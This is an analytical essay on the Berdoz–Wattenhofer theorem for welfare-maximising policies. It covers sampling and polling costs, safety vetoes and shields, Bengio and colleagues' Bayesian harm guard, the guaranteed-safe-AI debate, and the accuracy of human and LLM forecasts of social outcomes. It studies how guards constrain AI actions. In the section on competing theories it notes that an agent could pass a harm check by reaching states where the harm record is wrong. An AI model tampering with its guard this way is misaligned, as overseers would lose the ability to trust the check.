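
Six errors separate the planner's estimate of an action's value from the true value. The planner polls n people instead of all N. The model's wrong probabilities distort the expected welfare of the coming year, and the planner approximates that expectation by averaging only K draws. The wrong probabilities also distort the expected value of the later years, which the planner approximates with only C draws. Finally, the values of the C sampled states are estimates from one level further down, with the same six errors.

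Writing e₁ to e₅ for limits on the first five errors in the order just given, the error at height h above the bottom of the tree is at most

α_h = e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + γ(e₄ + e₅ + α_(h−1)).

Adding up the levels gives

α_H ≤ (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + γ(e₄ + e₅) + γ^H·ΔU) / (1−γ).

(The proof assigns zero to the bottom of the tree and limits the error there to the range of total welfare. That is right if the lowest utility is zero. With another scale, the planner should start from the lowest possible welfare instead.)

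The planner acts greedily on these estimates, which multiplies the error by up to 2/(1−γ), as in the bound by Singh and Yee. More draws reduce e₁, e₃ and e₅, but e₂ and e₄ come from the model and no amount of computing changes them. Using Pinsker's inequality, the proof limits e₂ to √(2d)·ΔU and e₄ to √(2d)·ΔU/(1−γ), where d is the largest KL divergence in any pair. Their combined contribution to the loss is at most

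√(8d)·ΔU / (1−γ)³,

and requiring this to be smaller than ε gives the theorem's condition. The first factor of 1/(1−γ) is the range of future welfare, the second comes from errors that add up through the levels of the tree, and the third comes from greedy choices repeated every year. Pinsker's inequality squares all three, which produces the sixth power.

### The cost of one decision

Suppose the public body has a perfect model, so the planner's errors can use the whole tolerance. Dividing that tolerance, 0.5 of total welfare, by the horizon twice and then by two leaves 0.0025 for each estimate. The proof splits this equally among polling, the K draws, the C draws and the years beyond the tree, so each may contribute at most 0.000625. With δ = 0.05, the theorem gives the following figures.

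| Parameter | Value for the public body |
|---|---|
| Depth H | 71 years |
| Draws for next year's welfare, K | 3.9 billion per action |
| Draws for later years, C | 310 billion per action |
| Model calls for one decision | about 10⁸⁸⁷ |
| People polled, out of 1 million | 999,870 |

C is 81 times K because the later years account for nine times as much welfare as the coming year, and the number of draws grows with the square of the range. A computer making 10¹⁸ calls a second for the age of the universe would complete about 4 × 10³⁵ calls.

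The figure assumes a model with no error. If the model's error uses up half the tolerance, which requires a divergence of at most 8 × 10⁻⁹ nats, the planner has to be twice as precise and the number of calls rises to about 10¹⁰¹³. With a perfect model and a tolerance of 5, half the whole range, one decision still takes about 10⁵⁰¹ calls. Shortening the effective horizon to two years, with the tolerance at 5% of the range, reduces the number of calls to about 10⁷³.

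Berdoz and Wattenhofer also give a version with δ = 0, using their lemma to count a rare bad estimate as a loss in expected value. This version takes about 10⁹²⁸ calls.

None of this contradicts their claim that such policies exist and are "computable", meaning that the number of calls and ballots does not depend on the number of states. They leave open whether an efficient policy exists, one for which that number grows only polynomially as the tolerances shrink.

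### Asking a million people

The poll must include nearly everyone, mainly because it must be accurate to 0.000625. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people estimates an average on a scale from 0 to 1 to within about 0.03. Under the usual worst-case bound, reaching 0.000625 with 95% confidence for just one state already takes about 825,000 people out of a million. The poll needs still more people because it must be accurate for every state in the tree at once.

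The number of people required levels off as the population grows. Under the utilitarian rule it never exceeds 2K, but 2K is 7.7 billion here. Each person also has to rate every state that the model generates. In practice, the body would need a second model to predict the ratings, and the theorem does not cover that model's errors.

Welfare functions that give more weight to the worst-off need larger polls. The table applies the paper's polling bound to the simpler task of estimating the welfare of one state to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, in a very large population with utilities between 0.1 and 1.

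| q | Welfare if two people have 0.9 and 0.1 | People polled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 0.50 | 600 |
| 0 (Nash) | 0.30 | 4,300 |
| −1 | 0.18 | 240,000 |
| −5 | 0.11 | 8 × 10¹² |
| −∞ (egalitarian) | 0.10 | 95% of the population |

Some of this growth comes from loose inequalities. For q = −1, an ordinary large-sample approximation suggests that about 1,400 people would be enough even with the least favourable mix of utilities. But some of the growth would remain with tighter inequalities. If one person in a town of 100,000 has a utility of 0.1 and everyone else has a utility of 1, that person lowers welfare from 1 to 0.87 at q = −5. A poll of 10,000 residents would miss them nine times out of ten.

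Under the egalitarian rule, welfare is the utility of the worst-off person. If the poll misses that person, the estimate can be wrong by almost the whole range, however many others are polled. The chance of missing them is 1 − n/N, so 95% confidence for one state requires polling 950,000 people out of a million. If a different person is worst off in each of 1,000 states, 95% confidence in all of them requires polling all but 50 people. Allowing a larger error does not reduce these numbers in the worst case, because the poll must still include the worst-off person. Berdoz and Wattenhofer exclude the egalitarian rule from their theorem for this reason.

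Under the utilitarian rule, the body avoids most of the polling if it can list its 1,000 states and solve the model exactly. An error of 0.0125 in the welfare score then uses at most half the tolerance, and about 34,000 people, each rating all 1,000 states, are enough for 95% confidence.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the proof

The theorem's condition is sufficient, but a model can fail it badly and still support a good policy. For models built from fresh random samples, a result by Agarwal and colleagues guarantees a policy within the body's tolerance with 52,000 samples per pair, if its unspecified constant is 1. When all 1,000 next states are equally likely, a model built from that many samples typically has a divergence of about 0.01 nats, some 300,000 times the theorem's limit.

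That result relies on random errors cancelling out. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of guarantee, which holds for any model within the limit, however its errors arose. In that comparison, two steps in the proof make the condition stricter than necessary.

One source of looseness in the bound is a factor of 2 in the lemma that converts a model's error into an error in expected welfare. The proof measures welfare from its lowest value, which counts misplaced probability twice. Measuring from the midpoint of its range, as in the derivation of the simulation lemma, removes the factor of 2. The permitted divergence then rises by a factor of 4, to 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

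The other adds a factor of 100, because the proof compares the planner's estimates with the best values in the true world, and the greedy bound then multiplies the model's error by a third factor of the horizon. If we instead compare the estimates with the best values in the model, the greedy bound applies only to the errors from drawing and polling, and the simulation lemma covers the model's error with two factors of the horizon. For a planner that solves its model exactly, the loss in the social decision process is then at most 2·ΔU/(1−γ)² times the total variation distance, or 200 times that distance for the public body. The model may therefore have a total variation error of up to 0.0025 in every pair, which a divergence of at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ nats guarantees. The same change works for sparse sampling if the body reserves part of the tolerance for the planner's errors.

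No proof that limits only the model's KL divergence can permit more than about 0.0004 nats. Suppose welfare is 1 a year until a permanent collapse and 0 afterwards. Action A carries a 3.2% annual risk of collapse and action B a 4.2% risk, but the model predicts 3.7% for both. The planner cannot tell the actions apart, so it may choose B, which is worth 0.56 less than A. This loss exceeds the tolerance, although the model's divergence is below 0.0004 nats for both actions.

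| Condition for a tolerance of 0.5 | KL limit (nats) | Observations to check one probability |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 61 million |
| Without the factor of 2 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 million |
| Simulation lemma, model solved exactly | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 150,000 |
| Most that any condition could permit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,800 |

The proof method thus accounts for a factor of at least 400 and at most about 13,000. The remaining data requirement is still hard to meet, because even at the most generous limit, checking one yes-or-no probability for one pair would take 4,800 observations of the same action in the same situation, and a country provides one observation a year.

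### How much of the planning cost is avoidable

With only 1,000 states, nearly all of sparse sampling's computation is unnecessary, because its tree contains the same states over and over. The body can instead write down the whole model and update the value of every state repeatedly until the values settle. This takes about a billion multiplications, or a second or so on an ordinary computer. Kearns and colleagues point out that sparse sampling can also merge copies of a state at the same level, so that no level has more nodes than the number of states it can reach. With C and K unchanged, merging alone reduces the number of calls from 10⁸⁸⁷ to about 2 × 10¹⁷.

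The theorem is meant for worlds with far more states, where a planner that can only draw samples may need a number of them that grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Kearns and colleagues prove this with the same kind of tree that Du and colleagues use, in which only one end point carries a reward. In a version for the public body, one action out of ten is right in each of 20 years. If the country takes the right action every year, welfare is 1 forever afterwards; on every other path it stays at 0. The right path is worth 10 × 0.9²⁰ = 1.2 at the start, more than twice the tolerance, so the planner has to search a large share of the 10²⁰ paths.

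The wide gap between 10²⁰ and 10⁸⁸⁷ predates the changes for social welfare, since the original formula gives about 10¹⁰⁶⁹ calls for the same body. Kearns and colleagues suggest drawing fewer samples at deeper levels, where errors matter less, and report that one such scheme reduces the running time to its square root. The square root of 10⁸⁸⁷ is still about 10⁴⁴³. Later planners sample more selectively. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) describes one that uses the results so far to decide which actions to sample next, and another that skips branches once bounds on their value rule out any effect on the decision.

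*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) avoids branching by drawing one shared set of possible states for each future step, instead of a separate set for every action in every state. It weights each shared state by how likely a particular action is to lead there. Each added year adds a layer of states rather than multiplying the size of the tree, so with 10,000 shared states a year, 10 actions and 71 years, the planner computes about 7 × 10¹⁰ weights. Whether 10,000 states a year would be enough depends on the world.

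Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that the amount of data needed can grow only polynomially with the horizon, under conditions that the lower-bound tree violates. The main condition is overlap, which means that the shared states must include enough of the states each action leads to. In the tree, every action leads to a separate part of the future, so one action's samples are useless for evaluating another. In an economy, this year's budget choices may lead to largely overlapping distributions of growth and unemployment, which would suit the method. But an action that makes a rare disaster possible would not overlap with the others, and safety guarantees matter most for such actions.

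The method also needs the probability of each transition, or an approximation to it, whereas ordinary sparse sampling needs only sampled transitions. A world model that assigns probabilities can supply them. Better planning may therefore remove most of the computation in favourable worlds, but it does not make the model more accurate.

### The authors' verdict

Berdoz and Wattenhofer draw the same distinction. They expect that a more efficient planner could partly solve the sample complexity problem, but that building sufficiently accurate models would remain difficult. They therefore doubt that a society could rely mainly on such a policy to make decisions, since its only goal would be to maximise a dubious approximation of social welfare.

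The first limitation they list is that measuring a model's KL divergence from the truth exactly requires already knowing the truth. They suggest using a conservative estimate of the accuracy instead, but the condition applies to the worst of possibly infinitely many state-action pairs, and an estimate from data covers only pairs like those in the data.

The other practical limitations concern the people who supply the ratings. The theorem depends on how far their utilities can be measured and compared. It assumes that they can observe and judge an entire state of society, although most people see only a small part of it. The paper proposes an extension to partly observed worlds. The theorem also assumes that preferences never change. The public body's plan looks 71 years ahead, so the theorem assumes the same million people with the same preferences for that whole period, although many of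 them will die during it.

They consider their bounds poor for welfare functions other than the average and for discount factors close to 1, and hard to improve in both cases. They think assumptions about how utilities are distributed are more promising. For example, if people's ratings of a state had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of the largest possible 0.5, a poll of a large population could be as accurate with about 1/25 as many people.

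*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies how to combine conflicting preferences when one algorithm's decisions affect many people. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, finding the best rule becomes a linear optimisation problem, and a planner can maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. The paper tests this on real preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, chatbot responses and trolley problems. Such limits would address one weakness of the utilitarian score, which allows a large loss for a few people in exchange for small gains for many. To apply them, a government would still have to predict how each decision affects each person.

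Berdoz and Wattenhofer say on their project page that the accuracy condition may be hard to satisfy in practice. Where full alignment is impractical, they recommend using the model only to block harmful actions that another system proposes.

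## Using an imprecise model to veto actions

A veto only removes options and leaves the choice among the rest to another policy, such as a ministry, a committee or a language model. The public body then has to prove only that each decision leaves a good future within reach, not that it is close to the best. This is a weaker claim and should need a less accurate model. Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe a veto that works with any policy, even one whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

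### What an ω-safe policy promises

The promise depends on a floor ω for future welfare. An action a in state s is safe if

Σ p(s'|s,a)·𝒲*(s') ≥ ω,

where 𝒲*(s') is the highest expected discounted welfare that any policy could reach from s'. A policy is ω-safe if, in any given state, every action that it might take meets this condition with probability at least 1−δ. For the public body, ω = 5 means that each action must leave half of the greatest possible welfare within reach.

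The condition applies to the average over next states. An action with equal chances of leading to a state worth 10 or to a permanent collapse worth 0 averages 5, so it counts as safe. On their project page, Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe a safe policy as one whose every action keeps welfare above a threshold, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

The condition also concerns what some policy could achieve, regardless of what the policy in charge does. Suppose welfare is 0 each year until the government enacts a reform and 1 every year afterwards. Postponing the reform is safe because it leaves the reform available next year. The veto limits irreversible losses, but it would let the government postpone the reform every year, for a total welfare of 0.

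### The test for a single action

The body does not know p, so it cannot check the condition directly. In the theorem by Berdoz and Wattenhofer, a sparse-sampling planner estimates the action's value, Q̂(s,a), and the veto lets the action through only if

Q̂(s,a) ≥ γω + U_max + α.

An action's value is the expected welfare of the coming year plus γ times the best expected welfare after that. The coming year can contribute at most U_max, so if an action's true value is at least γω + U_max, the best expected welfare after that year is at least ω. The threshold adds an allowance α to cover the error in the estimated value. For the public body, the threshold is 0.9 × 5 + 1 + α, or 5.5 + α, on a scale that ends at 10.

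Using U_max for the coming year makes the test harder to pass for actions that sacrifice welfare in that year. Suppose a painful reform brings welfare of 0 next year and then a future worth 6, which is more than the required 5. Its value is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and it fails the test even if the model is perfect. An action that brings welfare of 1 next year and a future worth 5 has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and passes. The body could avoid this bias by estimating the value of the future separately and comparing that with ω.

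The allowance α has three parts:

- The model error is 2ΔU√(d/2)/(1−γ)², where d is the largest KL divergence in any state-action pair. For the public body this is 200√(d/2).
- The sampling error comes from the planner's limited number of draws and from polling only some of the people. It shrinks as the planner draws more and polls more.
- The horizon error is γ^H·ΔU/(1−γ), or 10 × 0.9^H, for a planner that looks H years ahead.

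The table leaves out the sampling and horizon errors and shows what the model error alone does to the threshold when ω is 5.

| Largest KL divergence (nats) | Model error in α | Estimated value needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 25.5 (impossible) |
| 0.001 | 4.5 | 9.97 |
| 0.0002 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.00001 | 0.45 | 5.95 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁸ (the limit for near-optimality) | 0.02 | 5.52 |

If the divergence exceeds about 0.001 nats, no action can pass, because the estimate needed to pass would be above the maximum of 10. This limit is about 32,000 times looser than the one for a near-optimal policy. At a divergence of 0.0002 nats, which supported only a meaningless tolerance of 40 for near-optimality, every action with an estimated value of at least 7.5 passes. However, the estimate can be 2 too low, so an action is sure to pass only if its true value is at least 9.5.

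Lowering the floor does not help much. At ω = 0 every action is safe by definition, yet the test still blocks all of them once the divergence exceeds 0.004 nats. Raising the floor requires a much more accurate model. To exclude an action that carries a 1% risk of immediate collapse and otherwise leads to the best possible future, the body must set ω above 9.9. The largest permitted divergence is then 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats, only 13 times the limit for near-optimality.

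### What the test costs to run

Looking only H years ahead makes it harder for an action to pass in two ways. The planner counts all later years as worth zero, which lowers the highest possible estimate from 10 to 10 − 10 × 0.9^H, and the horizon error raises the threshold by 10 × 0.9^H. Together, these effects mean that no action can pass when H is 14 or less, even with a perfect model and unlimited draws.

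At a depth of 20 years, the highest possible estimate is 8.78 and the threshold is 6.72 before sampling error, so the sampling error can be at most 2.07. If the model is perfect, the body polls everyone, δ is 0.05, and the planner makes equally many draws for the coming year and for later years, then the planner needs about 340,000 draws of each kind for every action at every point in its tree. That comes to about 10¹³⁰ calls to the model for each action it judges. A depth of 16 years needs the fewest calls, about 10¹¹⁶ per action. This is far below the 10⁸⁸⁷ calls needed for a near-optimal decision, but no computer could make that many calls in either case. Polling 1,000 people instead of everyone would add about 5.4 to α at a depth of 20 years, which is enough on its own to block every action.

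As with near-optimal planning, the body avoids this requirement if it can list its states and solve the model exactly. Doing so also removes the sampling and horizon errors.

### How much data the weaker promise saves

At the limit of 0.001 nats, the model's estimate of a 50% probability must fall between 47.75% and 52.25%. Checking one such probability takes about 1,900 observations, compared with 61 million for near-optimality. Learning all 1,000 next-state probabilities by counting takes about 490,000 samples per state-action pair, compared with 16 billion for near-optimality.

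The theorem adds the same α to every action, which makes the veto seem to need more data than it does. Suppose the body knows everything except the annual risk of permanent collapse, and welfare is 1 until then. The future is worth at least 5 as long as the risk is at most 7.8%. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 37 trials without a collapse are enough to show with 95% confidence that the risk is that low. In the earlier example, choosing between two actions to within the tolerance of 0.5 took about 1,000 trials.

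The saving in trials depends on how bad a future must be for the body to call it destructive. With ω = 9, the risk can be at most 1% a year, so the body needs about 300 trials without a collapse. Even 37 trials would be hard for one country to collect, but pooled records might supply that many for a common decision.

### When the veto blocks everything

After the veto removes some actions, the probabilities of the remaining ones must be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a policy picks action A with probability 60%, B with 30% and C with 10%, and C fails the test. The remaining actions have a total probability Π(s) of 0.9, and dividing by it gives A two thirds and B one third. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's printed formula divides by 1−Π(s) instead, which would give A a probability of 6. The conference version contains the same formula. The error is almost certainly a slip, and it does not affect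 the theorem, which depends only on which actions remain possible.

If no action passes, the system stops operating, and society may already be in a destructive state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer say that, with high probability, it is not, but this does not follow from their definition. The last action may have passed because its average outcome was good and still have led to a bad one. With a perfect model and ω = 5, an action with a 45% risk of immediate collapse passes if it otherwise leads to the best possible future. After a collapse, every action is worth 0 and fails the test, so the system stops.

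Stopping also has consequences, because making no decision is itself one of the actions and not a neutral default. Suppose banks are failing and α is 2, so the threshold is 7.5. The model values a rescue at 7 and waiting at 4, so both fall below it. If the system then does nothing, the country waits, even though the model rates waiting 3 points lower than the rescue.

A body that uses a veto therefore has to name a fallback in advance and test it the same way. If the fallback also fails, the body has no certified option and needs another rule, such as taking the action with the best estimate or handing the decision to people. The guarantee doesn't cover decisions made by either rule, and with an imprecise model these may be most of the decisions that matter.

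### Guards that rely on other knowledge

A shield is an older kind of veto, from research on software verification. Engineers write a simplified model of everything that can happen, and a program computes the states from which a violation can still be avoided. The shield blocks any action that could lead out of those states. Suppose a government wants to keep public debt below 100% of national income. It knows that no spending plan raises debt by more than 8 points a year and that an austerity plan never raises it. The shield allows spending plans only while debt is below 92%, so debt stays below 100% forever, whatever policy proposes the plans.

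This guarantee requires no probabilities, but the figure of 8 points must be right in every year, including a year with a war or a bank rescue. Data is therefore needed to establish that figure rather than to estimate probabilities. In 2020, Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed a probabilistic version for worlds in which no action is completely safe. This shield compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action and blocks actions that are much riskier. At least one action always remains, so the shield never stops the system, but it doesn't guarantee a fixed level of safety. It also requires the relevant transition probabilities to be known.

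Robust planning uses a set of models instead of one. It puts a margin of error around each estimated distribution and assumes that the world will follow the worst distribution within that margin at every step. A policy's value under this assumption is a lower bound on its true value, provided that the margins contain the true distributions. The calculation is not much harder than ordinary planning if the worst case for each state-action pair does not depend on the others.

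If the estimated model predicts lasting prosperity after an action, robust planning with margins from Weissman's inequality can show that the action leaves a future worth 5 with about 58,000 samples per pair. The veto based on KL divergence needed about 490,000. Robust planning needs fewer because it calculates how much damage errors could do after each particular action, and the deduction is small if even the worst next state is fairly good.

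Robust planning can also allow for changes in the world after data collection ends. Laixi Shi and colleagues proved in 2023 that, when the possible change is measured in total variation distance, finding a policy that is nearly the best in the worst case takes no more samples than ordinary planning, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With a distance of 0.2, the public body needs about 2,000 samples per pair. But if a fifth of the probability could move to permanent collapse each year, a future that looks worth 10 has a guaranteed value of only 2.9. The body must also use information from outside the data to justify the distance of 0.2.

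### A bound from competing theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard that does not require the true model. The guard keeps a list of theories about the world and gives each a weight, which rises or falls with how well the theory predicts the data. When another system proposes an action, the guard looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic by choosing the one with the largest product of weight and predicted probability of harm. It uses that theory's predicted probability of harm as its bound on the risk.

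Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the risk of a certain action under each is 0.1%, 5% and 60%. The weighted average risk is about 1.1%. The guard instead uses the risk from the theory with the largest product of weight and risk. The products are 0.0009, 0.0045 and 0.006, so the guard uses the third theory and reports a risk of 60%. If new data reduce that theory's weight to 0.1%, its product falls to 0.0006 and the reported risk drops to the second theory's 5%.

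Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent observations, the reported risk is at least the true risk after some finite amount of data, provided the true theory is on the list with a weight above zero. The proof does not establish how much data is enough. They also treat data that are not independent, and note that in general a tighter bound holds with a lower probability.

A standard result on Bayesian updating is that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its starting weight. If the body starts with 1,000 equally likely theories and δ is 0.05, it must keep considering every theory with a weight of at least 1 in 20,000. Each observation raises the true theory's log-odds against a false one by the KL divergence between them, on average. If the true risk of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, the divergence from a theory that puts it at 1 in 1,000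 is 0.00067 nats, so the body needs about 15,000 observations to dismiss that theory. Even when it weighs theories this way, the body still needs a lot of data to learn about rare events, but it can use the weights to identify the risks it cannot yet rule out.

The definition of harm causes another difficulty. If the guard learns about harm from a record, an agent can pass the guard's check by reaching states in which the record is wrong, just as a government agency that reports its own results could misreport them. Bengio and colleagues include this kind of tampering in their framework.

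| Guard | What the body must know | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| ω-safe veto | A limit on the model's KL divergence in every pair | Some policy can still reach expected welfare ω |
| Shield | A simplified model that includes everything that can happen | The country never enters a forbidden state |
| Robust planning | A set of models that contains the true one | A floor on a policy's value |
| Bayesian bound | A list of theories that contains the true one, and enough data | A ceiling on the risk of a proposed action |

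All of these guards also need a threshold. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, argues that a guard that blocks actions on predicted harm has to trade false alarms against rare catastrophes, and that this is a value judgement. Choosing ω is also a value judgement, so no theorem can determine the right value. For example, a public body that sets ω at 5 has decided that it would accept losing half of the possible future.

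### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) brought such methods together as a research programme. A guaranteed safe system has three components: a world model, a safety specification that describes what the system must or must not do, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The veto fits this description, with p̂ as the model, ω as the specification and the test on Q̂ as the verifier. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research, took up the approach in its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple designed.

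The definition calls for a world model that covers all potential future effects relevant to the specification and errs on the side of caution where feasible. Critics object that building such a model is nearly the whole problem. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof concerns symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model does, and that nobody has good enough models of people or societies. A commenter in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that if the model cannot tell safe code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw, a cautious verifier will never let any code run. The commenter expects that a model able to make such distinctions would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system under control.

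The public body's numbers support this objection. A cautious test can compensate for an imprecise model only by blocking more actions, and above 0.001 nats it blocks all of them. There are also errors that no limit on p̂ covers. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction alone does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through the observations, the system's memory, the execution of its actions and later updates.

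Supporters reply that a guarantee does not need a complete model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people use the system. The shield for public debt needs only two facts about spending. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that systems learn such simplified models themselves, in a form a verifier can analyse, and cites work in which the simplification's error can be measured.

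I find that this reply works for narrow specifications and not for broad ones.

A debt ceiling depends on a few quantities a government can measure and partly control. The ω-safe veto's specification is total social welfare over the whole future, which almost anything that happens to a country can affect. A public body that wants a guarantee is therefore better off with several narrow limits than with one floor on welfare, although the limits will not protect it against harms it did not think to list.

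AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks line by line, which greatly reduces the verifier's work. For software, this can remove most of the work, because the code is already a nearly complete model of what the program will do. For a society, better proofs reduce the need for data only to the extent that existing proofs require more than necessary. In the veto theorem, for example, measuring welfare from the midpoint of its range halves the model error. The largest permitted divergence then rises from 0.001 to 0.004 nats, and the number of samples per pair falls from about 490,000 to 120,000.

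Beyond that point, a proof cannot replace observations. If an action has been tried only 20 times, with no collapse, its annual risk may still exceed the 7.8% that ω = 5 allows. The body can rule that out only with more trials or knowledge from another source.

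## Deciding whether such a policy may make social choices

A veto is one of four roles a learned policy could have in government. As an adviser, it predicts the outcome of each option, and people decide. As a delegate, it makes one kind of decision within bounds a legislature sets. As the main decision maker, it sets taxes and spending itself, and people at most review the results.

| Role | What the public body has to establish beforehand |
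|---|---|
| Adviser | How accurate its past forecasts on similar questions were |
| Veto | A limit on its model's error, or a narrow rule that needs no probabilities, plus a tested fallback |
| Delegate | That no choice within the bounds can do much damage, or that the policy is close to the best one within them |
| Main decision maker | That the policy is close to the best in every state the country may reach, by a welfare score that the country accepts |

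A policy that only advises does not need a proof that it is safe, as long as people compare its advice with what else they know and sometimes reject it. If ministers follow 95 out of 100 recommendations without checking them, nearly all of the policy's mistakes become decisions, and the body using it should hold it to the standard for a delegate.

Tight bounds on a delegate's choices can replace a great deal of data. Suppose a legislature can show that, in any year, the worst permitted choice lowers welfare by at most 0.05 compared with the best permitted one, including effects on later years. Then even a policy that makes the worst choice every year loses at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is the legislature's tolerance. The legislature needs evidence for the 0.05 figure, but showing that an effect is small is usually easier than measuring it exactly.

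### How well researchers predict social outcomes

Without such bounds, the guarantee depends on predictions about people. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested how well researchers can predict what happens to individual families. In their 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, covering the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction, and they had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

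The organisers scored 160 entries by R², which is 0 for a model that predicts the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect one. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is about 11% smaller than when predicting the average, and at 0.05 it is 2.5% smaller. A model with only four variables did nearly as well. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so their agreement didn't indicate that they were accurate.

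A low R² does not prove that a model's probabilities are wrong. If every family had the same 10% risk of eviction and chance alone determined which were evicted, a perfect model would predict 10% for each and have an R² of 0. A government also cares more about how many families lose their homes than about which ones.

Predictions about whole societies have not been much better. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), 86 teams of social scientists received past data on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and forecast each month of the following year. A second round, with 120 teams, allowed updates after six months. On average, the teams did no better than simple statistical rules, such as extending the historical average, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the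 public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject and used simple models based on past data.

### Simulated people

Both studies took place before current language models, which some researchers now use to simulate people. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as representative samples of Americans would in 70 survey experiments (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and were at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. The later published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on its appearance in *Nature*, warned that predicting people's responses is different from understanding people.

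A high correlation does not limit the size of the errors. If a model predicted every effect at twice its true size, the correlation would still be 1. Researchers nevertheless often validate simulations using correlations. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes checks based on correlations, comparisons of averages, and the direction of effects.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured the errors directly, using an experiment that had tested 11 ways of influencing people's views and behaviour on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) used the participants' profiles to predict each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and effort on an environmental task, on scales from 0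 to 100.

The models' error on individual answers averaged about 25 points, only slightly more than that of two simple regressions fitted to human data. Their error on the average effect of an intervention was 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4.

Making the simulated answers more realistic often made the predicted effects less accurate. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers increased the error in the predicted effects for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the models reason through a psychological theory, reduced the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. But without experimental results, a developer could not have reliably identified it as the better prompt.

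The models also linked belief and action too closely. The correlation between the two was 0.11 among the real participants, but ranged from 0.39 to 0.75 in GPT-4o-mini's answers, depending on the prompt. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which repeats published experiments with simulated participants, also finds that the simulated participants differ from humans in specific ways. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls replacing human subjects unreliable.

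### From points on a scale to probabilities

To compare these errors with the accuracy the theorems require, suppose the outcome had been a yes-or-no answer. An error of 9 points in the effect would then be an error of 0.09 in the probability of a yes. The table compares this with the error each guarantee permits in a probability of 0.5.

| Guarantee for the public body | Permitted error, in percentage points | How many times larger 9 points is |
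|---|---|---|
| Veto with ω = 5 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Value within 0.5 of the best, by the simulation lemma | 0.28 | 32 |
| The same, by Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem | 0.0125 | 720 |

The comparison is rough because it treats a score on a scale as a probability and one person's answer as the next state of a country. Newer models may also do better. But 9 points is an average error, while the theorems limit the error in the worst state-action pair, and a government would also have to predict effects over years. If the body's model had a total variation error of 0.09 in its worst pair, the doubled tight bound would give a tolerance of about 9 on a scale that ends at 10. With the regressions' error, the tolerance would be 5.6.

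### AI forecasters

AI systems have made faster progress in forecasting events. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The answers to the questions became known within four months, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

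The ten best AI systems of that summer also competed as a team against ten professional forecasters. They finished 0.26 points per question behind, a gap that could easily be due to chance, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. The institute acknowledges this weakness, and Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, stresses it in *Not So Fast*. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that on questions taken from prediction markets, no tested forecaster, human or AI, had reliably beaten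 the market price that came with the question.

Most of these questions are about whether something will happen, but a government needs to know what would happen if it acted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because the circumstances in which a government adopts a policy may themselves cause the outcome. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

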